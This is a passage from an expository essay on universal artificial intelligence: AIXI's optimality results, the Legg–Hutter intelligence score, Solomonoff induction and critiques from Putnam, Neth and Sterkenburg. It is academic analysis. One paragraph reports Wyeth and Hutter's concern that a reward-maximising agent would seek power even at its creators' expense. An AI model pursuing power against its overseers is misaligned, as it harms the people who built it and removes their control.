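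Hutter's main theorem is that if some policy is self-optimising in a class of environments, then so is the policy that maximises expected reward under a mixture of that class. The argument uses each policy's shortfall, which is how much less total reward it gets than an agent that knows the environment. The mixture's best policy has the smallest weighted sum of shortfalls. So if another policy has a shortfall of at most Δ in every environment, the mixture's best policy has a shortfall of at most Δ/w in an environment of weight w. Because w is fixed, the average shortfall per cycle still shrinks to zero, but this can take a very long time. For an environment with weight 2^(−20), the bound is about a million times Δ.

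The classes in question include bandit problems, sequence prediction, classification and repeated games. They also include ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and some policy visits every state again and again. In such a world no mistake is permanent. (If the agent discounts its rewards, its effective horizon must also keep growing, which the usual constant discount factor does not allow.)

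However, the agent in this theorem differs from AIXI because it uses a mixture restricted to the class in question, whereas AIXI's mixture contains every computable environment, including heaven and hell. Legg and Hutter overlook this difference when they write that AIXI provably converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can do so, and list bandit problems among the examples. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter concluded that without further assumptions about the reference machine, nobody can guarantee that AIXI succeeds in every bandit problem. Hutter's 2012 wording, that "a variant is self-optimizing", is accurate.

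Other researchers have studied *asymptotic optimality*, which compares an agent with the best it could still do from wherever its own actions have taken it. An agent in hell meets this standard perfectly, since no action could improve its position. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that researchers had conjectured that AIXI would converge to optimal action in every computable environment, but that it fails to do so for some universal priors. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proves asymptotic optimality guarantees for AIQI, an agent that has no model of its environment, and Self-AIXI, a relative of AIXI. Both eventually come within a set margin of optimal, provided that their prior gives some weight to the truth.

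Leike and Hutter conclude that no remaining optimality result for AIXI is both non-trivial and independent of the choice of reference machine. Since Hutter made the original case for AIXI, this amounts to retracting part of it. The remaining results are that AIXI is the best policy by the standard of its own prior, and that it inherits Solomonoff induction's predictive guarantees, but only for the consequences of actions it actually takes.

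### The Legg–Hutter score

Legg and Hutter turned the same mathematics into a measure of intelligence. They began with an informal definition, that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and translated it term by term. The score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = the sum of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ) over all computable environments μ.

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward that π earns in environment μ. Legg and Hutter consider only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, which removes the need for a horizon or a discount factor. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so simpler environments count for more.

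AIXI has the highest possible score, which follows directly from the definitions. The score is a weighted sum of expected rewards over environments. This equals the expected reward in the mixture of those environments, which AIXI is defined to maximise. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that they derived the score from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. AIXI's top score is therefore evidence that AIXI is intelligent only if there are separate reasons to think that the score measures intelligence.

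Legg and Hutter look for such reasons by comparing simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low because it doesn't exploit any regularities, even obvious ones. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low because it can only play chess. A simple learner does better than both. It keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, follows the table 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. If it also remembers its previous actions, it can succeed where the reward comes from alternating between "up" and "down".

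Planning ahead raises the score further. In one environment, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward or climb the ladder for none. In the cycle after climbing, it slides down and receives sixteen times the reward for resting. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, apart from the occasional random climb, but one that looks two steps ahead climbs every time.

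These comparisons suggest that learning, memory and planning raise the score as long as they are useful in many environments. Expertise in a single complicated environment adds very little. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect play would add at most 2^(−1000) to the total. An environment's weight depends on its complexity, which is different from its difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe, for example, an extremely intricate world where the agent gets the maximum reward whatever it does. They are unsure how well a person would score, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses.

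The score also ignores how an agent arrives at its actions, including how much time and energy it spends on calculation and where its knowledge came from. Leike and Hutter show that, if later rewards are discounted, an agent can get as close as you like to AIXI's score by looking up AIXI's early actions in a table. The table would be impossibly large, and an agent that used it would not be learning in any ordinary sense.

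*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to the quality of decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to weight them. Leike and Hutter show how much the weights matter by constructing a universal prior that gives every computable environment some weight, but gives 99.9 per cent of the total to a world in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. Under this prior, the original AIXI scores no more than 0.001, and any policy that starts with a different action scores more than 0.998. The score is well defined once someone has fixed the reference machine, but the choice of machine can determine which agents count as intelligent.

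### Where the reward comes from

Prediction needs no reward signal, because each prediction can be scored against the data. Observations alone do not determine how good an action is. Suppose two identical robots work in identical kitchens, and one owner rewards washing plates while the other rewards smashing them. Everything the robots could learn about plates is the same in both kitchens, but one robot should wash them and the other should smash them.

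Replacing every reward r with 1 − r makes this example formal. Leike and Hutter note that this turns a reward maximiser into a reward minimiser, and AIXI into a "twin sister" with the lowest possible Legg–Hutter score. The observations are the same in either case, so an agent could not learn from them whether it should maximise or minimise reward.

Legg and Hutter considered other ways of giving an agent a goal. A designer could build the goal in, but then the agent would have only that one. Explaining the goal in words assumes that the agent already understands language, and even a dog or a cat does not understand enough. They settled on rewarding the right behaviour, as people do when they train animals. They acknowledge that the agent then has to find out what the task is while learning to do it, so a poor result may mean that it failed at either.

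In the mathematics, the environment's program outputs the reward along with the observation, but in a real machine somebody has to supply the reward. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain, whose reward combines its battery level and the condition of its body with praise and punishment from teachers. He expects that without a teacher to guide it at first, the robot "would simply run out of battery". Such a robot would learn vision and language from scratch, but its data would not be raw in the way a webcam recording is, because a designer has chosen which bodily states are good and the teachers choose which behaviour to encourage.

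In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) generalise AIXI so that it no longer needs a reward signal. The environment returns only observations, and the agent maximises the expected value of a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each complete history of actions and observations. The original AIXI is the special case in which that number is the discounted sum of rewards. They are motivated partly by safety, because they think an agent that maximises an external reward would arguably seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards its creators chose to give.

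Some utility functions have no optimal policy. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t. The agent should press the button at some point, but waiting one more step is always better, so no policy is best. They exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means that a long enough initial part of a history nearly determines its utility. They prove that an optimal policy then exists.

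The designer must also decide how to value a history that breaks off, because AIXI's mixture, like Solomonoff's, includes programs that stop producing output. One common interpretation is that the agent has died, which counts the same as receiving zero reward forever. Under this interpretation, the choice of zero point on the reward scale can change what the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter report an earlier finding that an agent whose rewards are all negative then behaves suicidally.

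Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents come closest to deriving a goal from observation alone. Their utility depends on how surprising their observations are, so they explore without anyone having to reward them. But even their preference for surprise came from Orseau, not from the observations. An agent with the opposite preference could receive the same observations and seek out the most predictable part of its world.

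## The view that raw data and enough computation suffice in principle

The case for this view began in 1964, when Solomonoff argued that almost any problem of induction amounts to continuing a long string of symbols. Hutter made a stronger claim in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), writing that adding decision theory to Solomonoff's prior "solves all conceptual problems", so that "only" computational ones remain. In 2012 he called AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem (the quotation marks are his) and held that it "would be able to learn any learnable task". He answered doubts that one line of mathematics could contain intelligence by pointing out that repeating the rule z → z² + c produces endlessly intricate fractals, and that the complexity of chemistry emerges from a compact physical theory.

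Solomonoff, Hutter and Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind after writing a doctoral thesis on AIXI, each supplied parts of the argument. Put together, it has four steps:

1. A computable process, possibly with chance events in it, produces everything the learner observes.
2. A mixture of all programs, weighted towards the short ones, learns to predict any such process, and the complexity of the process limits its total error.
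3. An agent that uses those predictions to plan gets the highest expected reward.
4. Machines with finite resources can come near enough to this ideal for it to matter.

The claims about prediction and expected reward are theorems, but the view also assumes that the world is computable and that real machines can approximate AIXI closely enough. Most of the disagreement is about the second assumption.

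### What each step rests on

In *'Ideal learning' of natural language*, Chater and Vitányi (2007) assume that human speech comes from a computable process with random input. They call this a conjecture that nobody can verify, though evidence might one day refute it. They think the assumption excludes little that anyone would want to learn, because uncomputable sequences are more or less noise.

One example suggests that Solomonoff's theory would survive some failures of its assumption that the data come from a computable process. Suppose we list all programs in order and write 1 for each program that eventually halts and 0 for each that never does. No program can generate this whole sequence, but a short program can compute the first million symbols if it is given the number of 1s among them. It runs the first million programs in parallel until that many have halted, then writes 0 for the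 rest. The count takes only 20 bits to write down, so Solomonoff's predictor would do well on this sequence too.

A more serious gap is that a computable world need not be simple. A program that reads out a stored table of ten billion random bits is computable, but no learner could predict its output until the table ran out. The limit on total error is useful only if the world's complexity is small compared with the amount of data. Defenders usually reply that the known laws of physics are short, but a program must contain more than those laws to reproduce a particular stream of observations.

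The theorem on prediction is the firmest part of the argument. Hutter regards universal prediction as an "essentially closed" research problem, at least where the predictions don't affect what happens next.

The theorem on planning proves only that AIXI has the highest expected reward under its own prior. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* concedes that for agents, unlike for induction, "victory cannot be claimed yet". To get from high expected reward to general intelligence, Hutter went through the traits that people associate with intelligence, including creativity, reasoning and self-awareness, and argued that AIXI should have most or all of them. He had proofs for some, but wrote that "the majority has yet to be addressed". For example, AIXI has no built-in rules of logic, but Hutter thought that it might learn to reason logically because doing so would bring reward.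 This is plausible but doesn't follow from the theorem, and he listed it as something that would be very interesting to show.

Genewein and colleagues note that some algorithms can approximate AIXI on finite machines and are guaranteed to improve with more computing power. But brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains in intelligence. For instance, a search through all programs in order of length does about twice as much work for each additional bit. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, effective computing power would grow by a factor of ten billion, but the search would reach programs only 33 bits longer.

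Nobody proposes to build intelligence by brute-force search, which Genewein and colleagues observe fails even in chess. They note that progress comes from searching more efficiently, with better priors, heuristics and learned estimates of which moves are promising. They put more hope in training a large network to predict. They cite work showing that most of AIXI's computation could in principle be moved into its predictor, and suggest that designers could then add explicit planning. How closely trained networks approximate the ideal is an empirical question that no theorem about AIXI settles.

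"Possible in principle" can mean that the data contain enough information for an ideal learner, which the theorem on prediction supports. It can also mean that some physically possible machine could extract that information, which is a much stronger claim. A well-encrypted video, for example, contains enough information for an ideal learner, but as far as anyone knows, no physically possible machine could extract it. Whether anyone will build such a machine also depends on factors such as money, hardware and the supply of data.

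### Learning a language from what children hear

The most detailed application of the argument to human learning concerns grammar. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky hold that children hear too little to work out the rules of their language and must therefore be born with some knowledge of grammar. This is the argument from the *poverty of the stimulus*. One version starts from the observation that children hear many correct sentences but seldom learn which sentences are incorrect. Adults rarely correct children's grammar, and children tend to ignore the corrections they get.

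In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved a theorem that many cognitive scientists took to support this view. Suppose a language allows "good", "very good", "very very good" and so on, and a learner has to find out whether there is a maximum number of "very"s. If the learner guesses that there is no maximum and is wrong, every sentence it hears will still fit the guess, so nothing will correct it. If it always guesses that the longest string so far is the maximum, but there is no maximum, it will never settle on the right answer. Gold showed that no learner can succeed on every language in a family that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one.

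Chater and Vitányi reached a more favourable result by requiring the learner only to predict what speakers are likely to say next, whereas Gold's learner must identify the language exactly. Gold's learner must also succeed on any sequence that eventually includes every sentence in the language, even one arranged to mislead. Chater and Vitányi's learner uses Solomonoff's prior, and the speech it hears must come from a computable source.

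Their proof uses the theorem on prediction to limit the number of grammatical mistakes. When the learner gives probability to ungrammatical next words, it has less to give to the words that might follow, so its log loss increases. If it gives ungrammatical words a total probability of Δ, its extra loss is at least log₂(1/(1 − Δ)) bits, which is never less than 1.44 × Δ. The total expected extra loss is at most K(μ) bits, where μ is the process that produces the speech. The expected sum of the probabilities given to ungrammatical words is therefore at most about 0.69 × K(μ), even if the speech goes on forever. If K(μ) were a million bits, the learner could expect to guess an ungrammatical word fewer than 700,000 times in an endless conversation.

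The learner never makes the opposite mistake of treating a good sentence as impossible, because its mixture gives a positive probability to every sequence the source can produce. It may still badly underestimate a word's chances, but the expected number of times it gives the actual next word less than a hundredth of its true probability is at most about K(μ)/5.

The learner makes up for the lack of correction by treating a form's absence as evidence against it. A child who has heard "went" thousands of times and never "goed" has good reason to think "goed" is wrong, since otherwise somebody would probably have said it. Chater and Vitányi apply the same reasoning to subtler rules. English speakers accept "Who do you think will win?" but not "Who do you think that will win?", and a well-known textbook concludes that such a constraint must be innate because it only rules sentences out. The theorem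 shows that this inference is invalid, because a learner that kept expecting the bad sentence would keep making errors until their total exceeded the limit.

The result depends on strong idealisations, which Chater and Vitányi set out. The learner performs calculations that no computer can perform, hears speech with no grammatical slips, and can listen for as long as it needs. Chater and Vitányi leave open whether a learner with limited computing power could extract nearly as much from the same speech, or almost nothing. They aimed to sharpen the debate over innate grammar and did not claim to have shown that children learn this way.

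The unlimited listening time matters because K(μ) covers much more than grammar. To predict what people will say, the learner must also know their conversational habits and what they know about the world. If all that came to a billion bits, the theorem would allow about 690 million grammatical errors, more than the number of words a child hears while growing up. An ideal learner might make far fewer, but the bound alone doesn't show that.

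The linguists Legate and Yang (2002) had already argued in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments* that children do not hear enough of the sentences that would rule out wrong hypotheses. A theorem about unlimited data does not refute this argument about quantity.

Another answer is that predicting sentences is the wrong test. In *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited*, Berwick, Pietroski and colleagues, including Chomsky (2011), consider the question "Can eagles that fly eat?" It can mean "Are eagles that fly able to eat?" but not "Do eagles that can fly eat?", even though both are sensible questions. English speakers know this without being taught. Berwick and colleagues argue that learning a language involves knowing which meanings a string of words can and cannot have, which is much more than a "capacity to produce just the valid word strings". Their direct targets were other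 statistical models of learning, but the objection applies to any learner judged only on predicting which words come next.

This objection is less damaging to an ideal predictor than to the simple models it was aimed at. Meanings affect what people say, so a learner that misunderstood the question about eagles would sometimes expect the wrong reply, which would increase its log loss. But this corrects only misunderstandings that affect conversation often enough to increase the loss substantially. The theorem doesn't constrain how the learner would interpret sentences that nobody ever says, and linguists draw much of their evidence from such sentences.

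Berwick and colleagues also cite an experiment that let young bees forage only on a few sunny late afternoons. On their first overcast morning, the bees found the food and correctly signalled its direction relative to the hidden sun, though they had never seen the sun in the morning. They evidently used something they had not learned from experience, and children may do the same with grammar. That would be compatible with Chater and Vitányi's theorem, because the speech around a child could contain enough information for an ideal learner even if real children need innate knowledge to use it.

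### Three frames of a falling apple

Chater and Vitányi let their learner have as much data as it needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made the bolder claim that an ideal reasoner would need very little. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), the stars begin to flicker in a code that delivers one bit per second. After seven weeks, people on Earth have a picture made of about 4.2 million bits. The next picture arrives ten years later. People as intelligent as Einstein are common in this world, and they spend the years between pictures working out the geometry and then the physics of the senders' universe, which takes them only a few pictures. The senders live so slowly that they barely notice the delay, and the reader gradually realises that the humans are in the position of a fast AI studying its makers.

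Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still rate Newtonian mechanics as more likely. He reasons that one bit of data can, on average, at best halve the probability left on rival hypotheses, so twenty well-chosen bits could pick out one hypothesis in a million. The basic laws of physics fit on a page, and a picture contains millions of bits.

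In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal replied with *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* In it, titotal grants that an AI could learn a great deal from its first few images. If an apple has turned slightly between two frames, the shift in the pattern on its skin is enough to suggest a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame makes acceleration visible. After that, the returns diminish quickly, and the two-thousandth frame adds almost nothing.

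The frames provide little evidence about the law of gravity. Newton's law implies that two apples half a metre apart attract each other, but with a force billions of times weaker than a gentle breeze, so a webcam would show them falling side by side without moving towards each other. Many explanations fit that. The ground might exert a constant pull on everything, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude more massive than anything in the picture, which Occam's razor does not favour. Even if the AI considered attraction between masses, it could not tell whether the force falls with the square of the distance or in some other way. Astronomers needed precise measurements of Mercury's orbit and of starlight bending around the sun to tell Einstein's theory from Newton's.

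At the end of the post, titotal reveals that its pictures of an apple and of grass were both computer graphics. The software that produced them contained neither theory of gravity.

One reader objected that Einstein's equations might look as simple as Newton's to a mind fluent in the relevant mathematics, and that titotal was confusing laws that are short to state with laws that are quick to simulate. The objection is fair for Solomonoff's prior, which ignores running time. But it doesn't help much with the apple example, because "everything accelerates downwards at the same rate" is shorter to state and quicker to simulate than either theory.

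Solomonoff's theorem does not settle the dispute in Yudkowsky's favour. Suppose that the program for constant downward acceleration is 500 bits shorter than a program that contains general relativity and a planet, and that both predict the same frames. The shorter program then starts with 2^500 times the weight and keeps that advantage, whether the camera records three frames or three million. If general relativity is true, favouring the shorter program will lead to prediction errors only when the learner observes something that the two programs predict differently, such as starlight near an eclipsed sun. The bound on total error allows for these errors, since it includes the complexity of the true process, but it does not guarantee that a small amount of data will identify the true law.

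In one respect, Yudkowsky's claim is almost too weak to dispute, because Solomonoff's learner gives a computable version of general relativity some weight before it has seen any data. The important question is how much weight the theory gets, and the rest of the image could affect that. Another reader suggested that a purely Newtonian world could not contain apples or grass, which depend on chemistry. If a program that derived them from deep physical laws predicted the details of the image even 500 bits better than a program that merely described them, the better prediction would offset its greater length.

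That isn't absurd. Such a program would also have to specify where the camera is, but about 330 bits are enough to pick out one cubic metre of the observable universe and one second of its history, and a photograph contains millions of bits. However, the laws don't determine most of the image, such as where a particular apple hangs or how its skin is mottled, and a plain description of shapes and colours might do just as well. Nobody has made the comparison, and the ideal version of it is incomputable. The safest conclusion is that titotal is right about the apple's motion, but that we don't know how much an entire image could reveal in theory.

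### No known obstacle, but no proof

The report by Genewein and colleagues is the most recent full statement of the view and also among the most cautious. Hutter and Legg are co-authors, so its reservations come partly from the people who built the theory. Hutter once compared AIXI to a complete theory of chemistry, but the report compares it to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a modern combustion engine. The report adds that universal AI theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI.

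Genewein and colleagues list several shortcomings besides incomputability. AIXI cannot represent itself as part of the world, because it considers only computable hypotheses and is itself incomputable. Average performance over every computable world may also be the wrong measure for a system meant to be useful in this one. They acknowledge that the choice of reference machine, which theorists often dismiss as irrelevant in the limit, may matter in practice. As a remedy, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor on it. That may well work, but the people who decide which sources are interesting would then supply much of the learner's prior.

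The report concludes that there are "some non-trivial arguments" that developers could push current methods as far as artificial superintelligence "without fundamental theoretical blockers". It defines artificial superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. The current methods are large-scale training to predict, together with active research on continual learning and on agents that build models of the world. But the report describes the arguments for this as "neither complete nor conclusive at the moment" and does not rule out that fundamental shortcomings of today's approach will become apparent in the near future.

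## The view that no learner is universal

In 1963, a year before Solomonoff's two-part paper appeared, the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no computable learner can learn every computable pattern. Critics who build on this proof accept the theorems about Solomonoff's predictor but deny that any machine could be universal in the same sense. In their view, a learner that can run must start with assumptions that suit some worlds but not others, and the theory of universal induction gives little help in choosing them.

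### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam was attacking Carnap's inductive logic. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, explains that Putnam took the goal of that logic to be a "universal learning machine" that meets two conditions. It should eventually detect any computable pattern, because human scientists could, and it should be computable, because otherwise nobody could follow it as a method. Putnam proved that nothing can meet both conditions.

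The proof uses a diagonal argument to build, for any computable predictor, a sequence that defeats it. At each step, it runs the predictor on the sequence so far and adds whichever of 0 and 1 the predictor rates less likely, or 0 if it rates them equally. The predictor therefore never gives the true next symbol a probability above one half. Because the predictor is computable, a program can carry out these steps, so the sequence is computable too. Yet the predictor never learns it, however many symbols it is given.

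Laplace's rule of succession is easy to defeat. It starts by giving 0 and 1 equal probability, then favours whichever has appeared more often. The recipe picks 0 first. Laplace's rule now gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so the recipe picks 1 next. That makes the counts equal again, so the recipe picks 0, and so on. Laplace's rule is therefore defeated by 010101…, a simple alternating pattern. A designer could change the predictor to recognise alternation, but the recipe would then produce a different sequence that defeats the new version.

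On its defeating sequence, a predictor loses at least one bit per symbol forever, which is no better than random guessing, while a program that generates the sequence would predict it without loss. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this failure only because no program can run it, so the recipe for constructing a defeating sequence no longer produces a computable one. A cleverer definition could not have made the predictor computable, because anything that learns every computable sequence must be incomputable.

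Carnap thought Putnam was asking for too much. One of Putnam's examples was a row of objects in which those at prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law, and that inductive logic need only cover laws in which each item depends on a fixed number of items just before it. This restriction may be sensible, but a learner limited to such laws is not universal.

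Putnam believed that ordinary scientific practice escapes the argument. Scientists consider theories as people propose them, and use the earliest proposal that still fits the data. If anyone ever proposes the right theory, scientists will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg, drawing on earlier work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, points out that the same difficulty arises in generating the theories. No program could generate a stream of proposals that contained every computable hypothesis and nothing else. A Bayesian learner with access to the same stream as the scientists would also do just as well. Unless human inventiveness is incomputable, Putnam's argument applies to scientists too.

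Solomonoff's theory relaxes the demand for computability and requires only that a program can approach M(x) from below. But a prediction is a ratio of two such values, and no program can approach that ratio from below. If one could, we could print ones until it confirmed that another 1 had a probability above one half, then print a 0, and repeat. This would produce a computable sequence that M mispredicts over and over, which is impossible because M learns every computable sequence.

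M's predictions are only limit-computable, which means a program's guesses eventually settle on the right value, but nobody can tell when. A learner with a deadline must stop refining its guess at some point. Sterkenburg observes that if a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

### The price of a powerful predictor

In the doctoral thesis *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), Legg calls the practical methods that researchers had derived from AIXI theory "a mere shadow" of it. Legg asks whether researchers had simply not found the right way to turn the theory into practical methods, or whether something more fundamental stood in the way. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006), which makes Putnam's argument quantitative, had already given part of the answer.

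Suppose a computable predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits, in the sense that it eventually stops making mistakes on each of them. Legg proves that the predictor's own complexity must then be at least about n bits. The predictor never learns the sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the one it predicts, so that sequence must have a complexity of more than n bits. But a program can generate the sequence by running the predictor and flipping each prediction, which takes only a short extra instruction. The predictor's complexity can therefore fall below that of the sequence by at most a small constant.

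A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences, but not every sequence up to a high level of complexity. For example, a predictor that always predicts 0 will eventually stop making mistakes on any sequence that ends in endless zeros, even if a billion random bits come first.

Legg shows that predictors of roughly the required complexity exist, but that the most powerful ones can't be identified mathematically. Past a certain n, a consistent formal system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns everything of complexity up to n bits. Legg puts this threshold on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine, and concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

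By this measure, a learning algorithm with short code is simple even if it builds a large network as it learns, so it will fail on some sequence about as simple as itself. A system already trained on other data can be far more complex, because its description includes what it learned from that data.

How much this matters depends on which sequences the world produces. Legg proves that one short, fixed predictor can learn every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, and uses the first one whose output matches those symbols to predict the next. If the world contains only sequences of this kind, Putnam's argument does not rule out a simple universal learner with unlimited time. But after 100 symbols, Legg's predictor needs more than 10^60 steps to make its next prediction.

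The problem returns when time is limited, because computing a sequence that defeats a learner takes hardly any longer than running the learner. A learner that needs one second per prediction will fail on some sequence that the same computer could print at about one symbol per second. The proof does not imply that nature produces such sequences, though an opponent with a copy of the learner could.

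### How much the reference machine matters

Solomonoff's predictor does learn every computable sequence, but there is a different version of it for every reference machine. The usual reassurance is the *invariance theorem*. For any two universal machines, there is a constant c such that the complexity of every object on one machine is within c bits of its complexity on the other. This is because each machine can imitate the other if it first reads a suitable interpreter. Putting the interpreter in front of a program for one machine turns it into a program for the other, so c is at most the length of the longer interpreter.

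*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* warns that the constant can be large for short strings and can matter in practice. *A Physical Framework for Algorithmic Entropy* gives a rough guess of "maybe 1000" for a similar constant in a related theorem. Whether a constant of, say, 1,000 bits matters depends on the amount of data. For a learner that sees a trillion bits, changing the machine alters the total log loss by at most 1,000 bits, or a billionth of a bit per symbol. For a learner that sees only 500 bits, a guarantee that allows 1,000 extra bits of loss is uninformative, because random guessing loses 500 bits in total.

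The theorem also applies only when the two machines are chosen before the object. Sterkenburg notes that if the object is chosen first, its complexities on two machines can differ by an arbitrarily large amount. For example, a designer could build a universal machine that prints the complete works of Shakespeare when it reads a 1, but ignores an initial 0 and then behaves like an ordinary machine. On this machine, the complete works have a complexity of one bit, and everything else is at most one bit more complex than on the ordinary machine.

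Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls some machines "gruesome", after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and has already been observed, or if it is blue and has not. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are grue" implies that the unobserved ones are blue. "All emeralds are green" seems the simpler hypothesis, but it is the more complex one on a machine whose basic instructions include "grue" and not "green".

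A small change can make the toy machine from earlier favour a switch from ones to zeros. Before the change, the probability of another 1 after four ones was 17/18. Suppose that 010 now prints four ones followed by endless zeros, and that "ones for ever" gets the longer code 01100. The probability of another 1 after four ones is then only 5/22, or about 23 per cent. If a 1 does appear, it rules out the switch to zeros, and the probability of a further 1 rises to 90 per cent. But the designer could have put the switch anywhere, so for any finite run of ones, there is a universal machine whose predictor makes 0 the more likely next bit.

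The falling apple example raises the same problem, because a machine with Einstein's equations built in could make general relativity the shorter explanation. The choice of machine can harm an agent even more, since some priors stop it from exploring.

### Agreement in the limit, or a learner that runs

Defenders reply that the differences disappear with enough data. Any two versions of Solomonoff's prior dominate each other, so anything possible under one is possible under the other. A classical theorem of Bayesian statistics then implies that, once the priors are rescaled to lose no probability, their predictions merge with probability 1. There are sequences on which the predictions never merge, but those sequences have total probability zero.

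The usual reply to incomputability is to approximate. Solomonoff called his prior a "gold standard" for induction systems, and *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) repeats the point that computable functions can approximate this prior increasingly well.

Neth argues that these two replies do not work together. Any approximation that a machine can run is a computable predictor, so it gives zero probability to at least one computable sequence, the one that defeats it. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, and then the theorem that guaranteed agreement no longer applies. They may therefore disagree forever, and only versions that nobody can run are guaranteed to agree in the limit.

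Two crude learners show how large the disagreement can become. The first treats every sequence as tosses of a fair coin. The second gives half its weight to the fair coin and half to "zeros for ever". If the data are all zeros, then after ten symbols the second learner is 99.9 per cent sure that the zeros will never end. The first is still certain that they will end, and gives a probability of one half that the next symbol is zero. Each further zero increases their disagreement. Neth cites a general result that if one learner gives some probability to an event that another rules out, the first must also give some probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they see the same data.

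One could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences. These would agree in the limit, but they would all fail to detect the same computable patterns, whereas Solomonoff's prior was supposed to assume only computability.

Neth also considers the reply that the approximations are only tools for reporting probabilities, and that the learner's real prior is the incomputable one. He grants that this would solve the problem, but doubts that a physical learner can have a prior it cannot represent or act on. His doubt seems right for any machine whose behaviour a program fully determines. Such a machine might keep improving its approximation as data arrive, but the whole process, including the improvements, is still one computable predictor.

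The dilemma shows that agreement is not guaranteed, but it does not show that sensible approximations would disagree about ordinary data. It is most damaging to the claim that the prior is objective. As Neth says, it raises no new problem for Bayesians who already regard a prior as a personal judgement.

### Whether simplicity does any work

Hutter treats Occam's razor as the foundation of universal induction, but Sterkenburg argues that the theorems depend only on dominance. The bound on extra log loss is −log w, where w is the weight of a hypothesis, and its proof requires only that every hypothesis has a positive weight. If a 10-bit program had a weight of 2^(−1000) and the rest were distributed in any computable way that gave every other program a positive weight, the predictor would still learn every computable sequence, though the loss bound for that program would be larger.

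Even the link between short programs and high probability depends on generating the program's bits by tossing a fair coin. If the coin lands on 1 nine times out of ten, a program of twenty 1s has a probability of about 12 per cent, while a program of four 0s has a probability of 0.01 per cent. Yet Sterkenburg proves that, taken over all suitable universal machines, a biased coin yields the same family of priors as a fair one. He concludes in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* that the apparent preference for simplicity is better understood as an assumption that the world is computable.

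A prior can depart only so far from simplicity. Its weights cannot add up to more than one, so only finitely many hypotheses can have a weight above any given positive threshold, and no prior can favour long programs over short ones in general. But a prior can still give very little weight to any particular short program, or to a million of them, and with a finite amount of data this can determine whether the learner predicts well.

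Sterkenburg also argues that calling a method an approximation of Solomonoff induction means very little. For any computable method, a designer can define a universal machine that imitates only that method within the permitted computing time, so a time-limited Solomonoff predictor on that machine is identical to the method. This holds even for a method that predicts every pattern will break.

A defender could fix an ordinary machine in advance and then ask how closely each method approximates the predictor defined on that machine. The comparison would be meaningful, but its results would depend on the machine chosen, and the theorems treat all universal machines alike. Sterkenburg thinks researchers would do better to work out their algorithm's inductive bias and what kinds of data it suits.

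### No free lunch

Machine learning has its own argument against universal learners. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and others proved "no free lunch" theorems, which state that all learning algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a simple version. A learner sees the correct labels for some items and has to guess the rest. If every possible labelling is equally probable, every algorithm has the same expected error rate on the unseen items, which is 50 per cent with two labels and 90 per cent with ten.

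Suppose there are twenty mushrooms, each either safe or poisonous, and the learner knows which label applies to nineteen of them. Of the roughly one million ways to label all twenty, exactly two match what it knows, one in which the last mushroom is safe and one in which it is poisonous. If all labellings were equally probable at the start, these two still are, so the nineteen examples have taught the learner nothing about the twentieth.

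The theorem is correct, but its uniform average gives every labelling the same probability, which is a very strong assumption. It amounts to assuming that the labels were chosen by coin tosses, which no learner can predict. Lattimore and Hutter point out that, on this assumption, a thousand years of blue skies would leave a green sky tomorrow just as likely as a blue one. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* calls the assumption absurd for any real situation.

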